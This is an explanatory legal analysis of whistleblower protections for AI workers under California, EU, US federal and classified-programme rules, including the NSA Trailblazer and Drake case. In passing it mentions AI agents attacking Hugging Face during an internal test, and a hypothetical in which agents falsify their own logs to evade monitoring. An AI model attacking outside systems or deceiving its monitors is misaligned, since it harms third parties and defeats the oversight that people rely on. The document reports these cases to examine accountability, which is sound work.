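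Many employees will find it easier to point to a breach of SB 53's rules. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

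OpenAI employees reportedly complained about weak monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. This part of SB 53 would have protected them, even if they had not predicted 50 deaths, as long as they were covered employees, had reasonable cause to believe that the company was not following its own published framework, and told a permitted recipient.

Covered employees may make protected reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes independent evaluators, journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can report incidents to that office. A developer may not use a contract to prevent protected reports, so a secrecy clause can't stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. But the ban doesn't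 cover a promise not to criticise the company in the press.

### Anonymous reports, lawsuits and the attorney general's count

Every large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or breach to use it, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for protection from retaliation. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI promises less to people who report safety concerns.

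At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the reporter has accused. This makes it harder for directors to claim they weren't told about a problem. However, SB 53 doesn't require an independent investigator or set a deadline for the investigation, so a company could send monthly updates for a year without reaching a finding.

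If a developer retaliates, for example by dismissing an employee, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it need not be the main factor. The developer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This arrangement suits secret work because the developer holds most of the records that could reveal its reasons.

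While the case continues, a judge can grant a temporary order, such as one restoring someone's job. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order remains in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees and keeps any remedies available under other laws. SB 53 also provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million for failures such as ignoring a published framework or not reporting an incident, but not for retaliation.

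From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It must leave out trade secrets and anything that could compromise an employee's confidentiality. The employees' original reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn how many employees reported concerns but not whether they were right. The attorney general does not have to count the employees who suffered retaliation.

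California's lawsuit against OpenAI won't directly test SB 53's whistleblower provisions, since it isn't a retaliation case. The first real tests will probably come from dismissed employees who can afford to sue.

### California's general whistleblower law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in any job. According to Debevoise, people who lose their jobs for raising concerns about AI safeguards could sue under it or under section 98.6, which protects employees who assert their rights under labour law.

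Section 1102.5 protects employees who have reasonable cause to suspect a violation of a state or federal statute or regulation and report it to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The section also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, and it forbids employers from retaliating because they believe someone has made such a report or may make one. The rules on proof are much the same as in SB 53. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This helps safety researchers, whose managers will often have seen the same test results.

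The main limitation of section 1102.5 is that the employee must suspect that someone broke the law, a gap the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter criticized. SB 53 narrows this gap by making some safety failures violations of state law. It also expressly preserves the right of employees outside its narrow definition of "covered employee" to report those violations under section 1102.5.

The engineer who maintains servers could therefore tell the attorney general that the company had abandoned monitoring promised in its framework. If the framework promised no such monitoring and the company had broken no other rule, the engineer would probably have no protection, though a covered employee who reported the same danger might.

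New York's equivalent, Labor Law section 740, is broader in this respect. It protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. It also covers former employees and some independent contractors. Two researchers doing the same job for the same company could therefore have different rights if one works in New York and the other in San Francisco.

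### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers that member states must write into their own laws. It covers reports of breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

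Explicit protection for these reports began on 2 August 2026, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. A law amending the AI Act, the AI Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and delayed the enforcement of some important duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The whistleblowing article, Article 87, keeps its original wording in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). But a delay can still affect whistleblowers indirectly, because a company can't breach a duty that doesn't yet apply.

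The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The report can concern a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely, or conduct that obeys the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

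The directive covers a danger only if it breaches an EU rule. Article 55 of the AI Act narrows this gap by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to secure their models, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This uncertainty affects the work that outsiders find hardest to see, including the internal test in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

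Whistleblowers can choose between the internal and official routes or use both. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel.

| Route | Acknowledgement | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: the company's reporting channel | Within 7 days | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement |
| Official: a national authority | Within 7 days, unless the reporter declines it or it could expose them | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
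| Public: for example, a journalist | None | None |

Feedback means telling the whistleblower what action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why. It need not be a final answer.

The directive protects a whistleblower who goes public if they have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline. It also protects one who has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an official report would probably bring retaliation or achieve little. This wording is stricter than Koivula and Koch's guide, which suggests that an unanswered internal report alone can be enough. A worker who relied on the guide could go to the press too early.

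The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, launched its own reporting tool in late November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to the providers of such models or of certain AI systems, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them track a report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The inbox could be as valuable as the anonymity, because an investigator who can't ask an anonymous source where to find a log may never find it.

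For its first eight months, the EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act offered confidentiality but no automatic legal protection from retaliation. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) passed on a warning that the EU whistleblower directive would cover reports about the AI Act only from August 2026. People who report to an EU body now qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. But Koivula and Koch, in guidance written before the tool existed, expected workers to be best protected if they reported through national authorities.

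The AI Office can do more with a tip than METR could in the Hugging Face inquiry. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. For some AI systems, the AI Omnibus also lets it order a company to preserve data, explain how the system works and admit inspectors to its premises. The Office can fine a company that gives misleading answers.

The directive makes retaliation easier to prove than California law does. The whistleblower has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had proper grounds. Employers can't use a contract, including an arbitration agreement, to remove these rights. A whistleblower may disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal the breach. The directive doesn't override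 rules on classified information or legal privilege.

In practice, protection depends on each member state's law. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted one by July 2025, but that the Commission had found weaknesses in several, including in their protection against retaliation. Some states may also be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. There has been little time to see how these protections work. Someone who made an official report on 2 August 2026 might not receive feedback until February 2027. However, member states must send the Commission yearly figures on the reports their authorities receive and the resulting investigations and outcomes, where they hold these figures centrally. The figures should eventually provide more information than California's annual report is required to include.

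### The proposed federal law

US federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The securities and trade-secret rules, for example, offer little protection to someone who reports a model that is dangerous but legal.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would change this. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report either of two things:

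- an AI security vulnerability, meaning a weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology
- an AI violation, meaning a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The last part is the most important because it would protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law, without requiring 50 potential victims or a particular job title. The bill would cover reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and superiors at the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive them.

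The bill has support from both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of it to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

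No opponent appears to have published a detailed case against the bill, but an employer could object to the phrase "appropriately respond". Competent researchers may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and a court would have to decide whether the worker's view was reasonable. Managers might also hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had once raised a concern. These are real drawbacks, but the bill wouldn't oblige a company to follow the worker's advice, and the company could still dismiss the worker if it could justify doing so on other grounds.

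An employer could also argue that more reports to officials would mean more leaks of valuable designs. This argument is stronger against protecting disclosures to the press, which the bill doesn't protect. Sayidali and colleagues have the opposite worry and want Congress to expand the current proposals.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress is considering new protection for whistleblowers and discussing whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 applies unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

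The most detailed recent plan is a draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, but leave in place state rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

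The draft has since been split into separate bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be recombined for a House vote in December.

Senators are negotiating their own version. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says it would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm and allow government auditors to test their products. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Trump has suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

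The House plan's effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions is uncertain. They are part of California's Labor Code and don't regulate how developers build models, so they might survive. But half of their protection depends on SB 53's safety rules. If Congress cancelled those rules, workers would lose their protection for reporting a developer's violations of them.

Section 1102.5 is more likely to survive a federal override because it applies to every industry. It also covers violations of federal law, so if the FRONTIER Act replaced California's safety rules with federal ones, a California employee could probably report breaches of the new rules under it. An override with weak replacement duties, or none, would do much more damage.

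### One warning, four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher in California is responsible for monitoring AI agents at a large frontier developer. She finds that the monitoring system misses agents that falsify their own logs, and she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is therefore breaking its published safety framework. The EU column in the table assumes instead that she works under an EU contract and reasonably believes the failure breaches the AI Act.

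| Recipient | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | EU directive | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected through the company's reporting channel; less certain for an informal conversation | Protected |
| The attorney general | Protected | Protected | Protected if she tells the equivalent, a national authority or the AI Office | Protected for the US attorney general; less certain for a state one |
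| An independent evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Generally not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only if she meets the conditions for going public | Not protected |

The S. 1792 column also holds only if her concern meets that bill's definition of a violation or vulnerability. Her protection depends as much on what she believes as on whom she tells. If she thought that the monitor was dangerously weak but that the company had broken no rule, section 1102.5 would not protect her, and SB 53 would do so only if the weakness created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

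The result for evaluators is the most awkward, because METR or Redwood Research may understand the problem better than a worker's manager or the attorney general's staff. If the company has authorised her to speak to them, doing so doesn't break its rules, but her legal protection depends on how that authorisation is worded. She could give the information to the attorney general, whose office could hire an evaluator to interpret it. In Europe, a company can pay a third party to run its internal reporting channel. If it chose an evaluator, telling that evaluator would count as an internal report.

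An employee who reports a danger to her manager and then talks to a journalist would still be protected for the earlier report, but talking to the journalist could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. In a California court, the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for talking to the journalist even if she had never told her manager.

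### What this means for the 2026 dismissals

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 worked on monitoring and safety, so they could plausibly argue that they were covered employees under SB 53. OpenAI reportedly accused them of sharing information with an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists such an organisation as a recipient of protected disclosures. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for the way he communicated with METR, and his messages broke a clear rule, these laws would probably not protect him. His assigned role as OpenAI's contact for METR could still matter, because it affects whether he broke a rule at all.

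The concerns they raised inside the company are a more promising basis for a claim. Balesni says he talked with a board member and a senior executive about monitorability. Those talks could count as a protected report if he had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's designs posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company was breaking its framework. A general argument that the industry should avoid a technique might not be specific enough. The wording of what he wrote at the time would matter a great deal.

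He would then have to show that this report contributed to his dismissal. If he succeeded, OpenAI could no longer rely on an unexplained "breach of trust". It would have to produce strong evidence of what he did and show that it would have dismissed him for that alone. How it treated comparable employees would be directly relevant. The three can't claim they were dismissed for the letter they published in October, because they had already lost their jobs by then.

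Wang's position depends on facts that neither side has published. Opening an executive's email is not a protected report, but if she had also warned her superiors about a qualifying danger, she could argue that OpenAI used the email as a pretext. The EU directive is unlikely to help any of the three unless EU law governed their employment.

A worker in California generally has one year to file a retaliation complaint with the state's labour commissioner and up to three years to sue under section 1102.5. The lack of a public lawsuit by late November 2026, less than two months after the dismissals, is therefore weak evidence that the three had no case.

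## Complaints about classified programmes: the NSA's Trailblazer and the inspector general

The laws that protect AI workers at commercial developers do not entitle anyone to disclose classified information. An engineer who works on a secret system for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, can lawfully describe it only to people authorised under federal rules. In 2002, a group of insiders complained through an official channel about Trailblazer, a secret NSA data-analysis programme. Auditors agreed with much of their complaint. The FBI later searched the homes of five people connected with the complaint, and prosecutors charged one of them.

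### The lawful route to Congress

An insider with a concern about classified work can tell a supervisor or an inspector general. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) adds a route to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, but only for an "urgent concern". According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, this includes a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse, or a violation of law. The problem must relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity and involve classified information. Lying to Congress about such an activity and retaliating against someone who reported an urgent concern also count.

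The procedure has four steps:

1. The insider takes the complaint to an inspector general. NSA staff can choose their own agency's, the Defense Department's or the one for the whole intelligence community. Under the U.S. Code, an official who receives a complaint on behalf of the Defense Department's inspector general must pass it on within 7 days.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* explains.
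3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or, for the community-wide office, to the Director of National Intelligence. That official has 7 days to forward it to the committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the insider may contact the committees directly. The insider must first give notice and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

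A credible complaint to the community-wide inspector general should therefore reach Congress within three weeks. That is fast, but 14 days is only long enough for an initial review, so a complaint judged "credible" has not necessarily been shown to be true. The committees then have to decide, usually in private, whether to investigate.

An insider may commit an offence by writing down a classified complaint at home. A newer version of the law, in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, requires inspectors general to help people submit complaints in writing or, if that isn't feasible, to make a written record of a spoken complaint.

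In 2019, an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's statements in a telephone call with a foreign leader. The inspector general for the intelligence community considered the complaint credible and urgent. In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the Justice Department concluded that the complaint was not urgent because the call was not an intelligence activity under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, and that the director therefore had no duty to send it to Congress. The congressional committees already knew that the complaint existed because the inspector general had told them, and the administration soon released it under political pressure.

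Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. This stops an agency head from blocking a complaint by deciding that it isn't an urgent concern, but the definition of the term still excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

The exclusion could affect complaints about AI. An engineer's complaint that a classified model identifies targets much less accurately than the agency has told Congress would probably qualify. But if the model works as described and the engineer thinks no agency should use it to choose targets, an inspector general could reasonably call this a policy disagreement.

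### Protection from retaliation

Despite its name, the ICWPA does not explicitly forbid retaliation. President Obama banned it in October 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), and Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine, 2019), Congress then addressed gaps in the protection of intelligence contractors in early 2018. A separate law covers members of the armed forces.

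| Rule | Whom it protects | What it forbids | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICWPA | Intelligence employees and contractors | Nothing; it sets out the route to Congress | No remedy for retaliation |
| PPD-19 | Intelligence employees, and others with access to classified information | Retaliatory job and clearance decisions | A president can withdraw it |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Employees and contractors of the NSA, CIA and other intelligence agencies, but not the FBI | Dismissal, demotion and similar retaliation | The president is responsible for enforcing it |
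| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | People with security clearances | Retaliatory clearance decisions | No review by a court |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of defence contractors | Dismissal, demotion and other discrimination | Excludes work for intelligence agencies |

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (section 3234) covers reports to supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees, among others. The employee must reasonably believe that the report shows a violation of law, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An NSA employee who warned about a dangerous but lawful system could therefore have better protection on paper than many AI workers in California. That protection is harder to enforce, because the employee can't simply sue the agency.

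The last law in the table does let a contractor's employee sue, once the Defense Department has had time to deal with the complaint. An engineer whose company builds an AI system for the Army could use this law after reporting a fault to an inspector general, but a colleague who reports the same fault in a version built for the NSA generally could not.

A whistleblower who thinks an agency has retaliated must usually go through that agency's own review first. Under PPD-19, they can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review. But inspectors general cannot make an agency reinstate anyone, as the Project On Government Oversight's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* points out. The group, which supports whistleblowers, also says the law has no explicit remedy for someone whose identity an official has exposed.

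### Security clearances and the Egan case

Agencies can also end someone's career in classified work by withdrawing their security clearance, and the Supreme Court has limited who can question such a decision. The Navy dismissed Thomas Egan from his job at a submarine base in Washington state after denying him the clearance the job required, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance.

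The Egan ruling makes it easier to disguise retaliation, although Egan was not a whistleblower. If an agency dismisses an engineer for complaining, an outside reviewer can ask whether its stated reason is true. But if the agency instead withdraws her clearance, saying it no longer trusts her judgement, most outside reviewers cannot examine that reason. Losing her clearance may also keep her from similar work at any other agency or contractor.

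The court argued that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that officials must predict who might reveal secrets. This is a serious argument, because a judge who restores a clearance by mistake can't undo the damage if the person leaks something. PPD-19 and section 3341(j) are a compromise that forbids agencies from using clearances to punish whistleblowers but keeps the review inside the executive branch.

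### The complaint about Trailblazer

The NSA began Trailblazer in the 2000 financial year to analyse the rapidly growing traffic on digital networks. The agency planned to build the system mostly from commercial technology and expected it to start working in 2009. International Business Times' *Edward Snowden demands 'iron-clad' whistleblower protections* describes Trailblazer as a tool for analysing mass data. Some NSA staff preferred ThinThread, a smaller system that the agency had developed in-house.

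In 2002, three former NSA officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, and Diane Roark, who had worked for the House intelligence committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. According to the Washington Examiner's *Claim*, Thomas Drake, who was still an NSA executive, endorsed the complaint under special confidentiality rules. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) reports that he had asked the inspector general's office to keep his part anonymous. He gave the auditors a large amount of material.

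These witnesses were well placed but not neutral, so the auditors also needed evidence from other people. Binney and Loomis had helped to develop ThinThread and had a professional stake in showing that the NSA had chosen the wrong system.

From April 2003 to May 2004, auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General's office investigated allegations about how the NSA had acquired two systems, Trailblazer and ThinThread. Their report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (December 2004), says they reviewed contracts, budgets and technical studies and interviewed NSA staff and contractors. Many interviewees asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management. The auditors limited their work to the allegations and did not review the NSA's wider management controls.

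### Which allegations the auditors supported

The Project On Government Oversight obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report in June 2011 under the Freedom of Information Act. The group's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the report's central conclusion, that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" to develop a system that could not fully exploit the intelligence available from digital networks. The auditors also warned that the agency might be developing a less capable long-term system that would take longer and cost significantly more.

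The complaint contained four specific allegations, and the public evidence for them varies.

| Allegation | What the public text shows |
|---|---|
| Trailblazer had wasted a sum of money, now redacted | The auditors found inefficiency and a risk of much higher costs. They told the NSA that "wasted" described the allegation and was not their own claim |
| The NSA disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs | The NSA called this inaccurate. The auditors rejected its objection, but most of their reasons are redacted |
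| The NSA modified or suppressed studies | The auditors appear to have defended this claim with evidence from anonymous sources; the details are redacted |
| A further failure by the NSA, apparently involving ThinThread | The redactions hide most of the allegation and the answer |

The auditors therefore supported the complaint that Trailblazer was inefficient, but the unredacted text doesn't establish fraud. The headline of emptywheel's blog post *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* presents the third allegation as a finding. That may be right, but the redactions make it hard to know how much the auditors proved.

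In July 2001, before the complaint, the National Center for Applied Technology reviewed Trailblazer at the request of the House intelligence committee, judged it poorly executed and criticised its expense. The auditors quoted this outside study, so their concern about the programme did not rest only on people who had favoured ThinThread.

The evidence about ThinThread is more mixed. An NSA team that tested it in March 2002 found little documentation and no proper way to judge whether it had succeeded. Users relied on personal contacts in the development team for support. The testers suggested ways to reduce these risks, and some of their technical findings were favourable. The NSA could therefore have had sound reasons to hesitate over ThinThread, even if it managed Trailblazer badly.

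The NSA's director disagreed strongly with the auditors and said leading experts had assessed the situation. The agency also said the auditors had documented no evidence to support the complaint of fraud, waste and abuse. It rejected two of their six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. By February 2005, however, a panel the director had set up was recommending a new schedule and budget for Trailblazer. The NSA abandoned the programme in 2006, after running far over budget. The cancellation suggests that the complainants were right about Trailblazer's prospects, but it does not show that their alternative would have worked.

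### What remains hidden

The sums of money, most of the technical comparisons and much of the NSA's reply are still secret. John Greenewald also requested the Department of Defense Inspector General's records on Trailblazer, in September 2013. Two and a half years later he received another copy of the report, much of it still blacked out. The inspector general cited national security, other laws that require secrecy, and the confidentiality of internal government discussions.

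One of those laws, from 1959, lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its organisation and activities. Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, because a description of what Trailblazer couldn't intercept would have helped people avoid surveillance. It is less clear why a cost estimate for a cancelled programme would still be dangerous decades later.

The redacted report also leaves the question of privacy largely unanswered. International Business Times reports that Drake had told the inspector general's office that he thought the surveillance was costly, ineffective and possibly illegal. The emptywheel post concludes that privacy protections do not appear to have been a significant part of the review. Even if a contracting audit showed that the NSA had chosen an inefficient system, it could not settle whether the agency was spying on Americans unlawfully.

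The report reached people with power over the NSA, because the auditors sent it to both intelligence committees and several senior Defense Department officials. Members of Congress could act on it more than six years before the public could read even a redacted version. It is unclear how much the report influenced Trailblazer's cancellation.

### The searches and Drake's prosecution

In December 2005, The New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants, and the FBI began a leak investigation. In July 2007, agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, whom prosecutors never charged. They searched Drake's home that November.

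Drake had also spoken to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, which published articles on waste at the NSA. He said he had not given her classified information. In April 2010, a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts. Five, under the Espionage Act, were for keeping national defence documents without authorisation, and the others were for obstructing justice and lying to the FBI.

Most of the Espionage Act charges against Drake concerned documents associated with his cooperation with the audit, according to the Project On Government Oversight. An insider needs documents to convince an auditor, but keeping copies at home may be a crime. The inspector general's promise of confidentiality did not permit Drake to keep classified papers.

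In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten felony counts against Drake, after withdrawing some of their evidence because the NSA did not want to reveal it in court. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding the authorised use of a computer, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011) reported that the audit was released after he had agreed to the plea, so the public could not read it while he was facing trial.

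Drake's lawyer, Jesselyn Radack, said in The Intercept's *Government Watchdog Conducting New Investigation Into Pentagon Whistleblower Retaliation* (2016) that he was not involved in the leak to The New York Times. The plea is consistent with that, because it established that he had misused a computer, but not that he had leaked a secret or been wrong about Trailblazer. The audit could support his complaint without showing that he had followed the rules on documents.

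The bans on retaliation in PPD-19 and section 3234 came too late for Drake. They now forbid the NSA to demote or dismiss someone for giving evidence to the inspector general. They do not protect a disclosure to a newspaper or give a witness immunity from prosecution for keeping classified papers. Someone in Drake's position would be safer asking the inspector general's staff to collect the documents than taking them home.

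### John Crane's allegations

Witnesses also have to trust the office that receives their complaint. The audit's opening pages advertised the Defense Department's hotline with the assurance that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected". But the law let an inspector general reveal an employee's identity without consent if this was unavoidable during an investigation.

John Crane was an assistant inspector general at the Defense Department until he lost his job in 2013. Three years later, he publicly accused former colleagues of revealing Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withholding and perhaps destroying evidence after Drake's indictment, and lying about it to a federal judge (Government Executive, 2016). He also alleged that officials had illegally given the complainants' names to FBI agents investigating the leak.

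The dispute over evidence had begun when Drake's defence lawyers asked for records of his cooperation with the audit. The Justice Department told the judge that most of the paper documents had been destroyed under "a standard document destruction policy", according to the South China Morning Post. The papers might have supported Drake's defence if they had shown that he kept certain documents to help the auditors.

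Several offices examined the destruction claim. In June 2015, Paul Wester (2015), the chief records officer at the National Archives, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to account for the records. Truthout's *Possible Pentagon Destruction of Evidence in NSA Leak Case Probed* reported that two other watchdogs were already investigating by then. In March 2016, one of them, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases for federal employees, found a "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing, according to Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*. It referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general.

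That finding justified an investigation but did not settle the matter. In April 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the office had preserved every record supporting the audit, and that the papers staff had destroyed were either duplicates or unrelated to it. The Special Counsel accepted these findings as reasonable, and Wester's successor, Laurence Brewer, closed the Archives' inquiry that October.

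The evidence therefore suggests that the office did not illegally destroy audit records, though its explanations were not always accurate. Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) reports that the Special Counsel's staff had been concerned about how the office preserved records, and that officials had corrected wrong information about the destruction. Drake's lawyers could not have known in 2011 that the missing papers were duplicates.

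Crane rejected the outcome and accused the investigators of "shielding IG misconduct". Michael Horowitz, the inspector general who led the inquiry, also chaired the council to which all federal inspectors general belong. It is reasonable to be concerned about his independence, though he worked for a different department and the Special Counsel reviewed his findings. Crane also had a personal stake, as he was pursuing his own complaint over losing his job.

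Government Executive's account of the outcome doesn't mention the allegation that officials gave the sources' names to the FBI, so that allegation appears to remain unresolved in public. The searches don't prove it, because the FBI could have learned the names from people at the NSA who knew about the complaint, or from its own inquiries. A dated record of what the inspector general's office told the Justice Department would be better evidence than the order of events.

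### Official secrets in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom also directs insiders to official recipients. Under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose information about that work without lawful authority. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure caused damage. A minister can extend the same rule to other people, potentially including an AI contractor, by formally notifying them.

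David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, gave documents to the Mail on Sunday in 1997. He said he wanted to expose wrongdoing and incompetence, and argued that a ban on such disclosures with no public-interest defence violated his right to free expression. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected that argument. A jury later convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

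The Lords accepted that the Act restricted free expression but considered the restriction proportionate because Shayler had alternatives. He could have gone to a staff counsellor for the intelligence services, senior police or law officers, or ministers. He could also have asked for permission to tell a wider audience and challenged a refusal in court. The ruling therefore depends partly on whether these officials would have taken him seriously, yet even if they had ignored him, he would have had no public-interest defence for going to the newspaper.

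Whistleblowers who go to the press are not much better off in the United States. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that a leak did more good than harm. The larger difference is the American route to the legislature, which has deadlines that make it harder for an official to delay a complaint.

In 2020, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform for England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints about official secrets. Parliament replaced older espionage laws in 2023 but did not add that defence to the Official Secrets Act 1989. A commissioner with access to classified AI systems could investigate a concern without making it public, so insiders would need the defence mainly when that process failed.

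### Why silence about classified AI proves little

AI companies are doing more defence work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Some of their staff may see problems they can't describe to colleagues, let alone to METR or a journalist. A military customer's secrecy can also prevent the company's own headquarters from learning about such problems.

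A complaint about one of these systems could reach Congress and leave no public trace. The insiders complained about Trailblazer in 2002, but the public could not read the redacted audit until 2011. With the same delay, a report on a complaint made in 2026 would appear in 2035. Someone would also need to know enough to ask for it, and Trailblazer had become well known partly because prosecutors charged Drake.

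A small number of public complaints about classified AI would therefore be weak evidence that the systems are safe, since insiders may fear losing their clearances or inspectors general may be investigating in secret. It would be equally weak evidence of a cover-up, since insiders may have found few serious problems or had them fixed after telling a supervisor.

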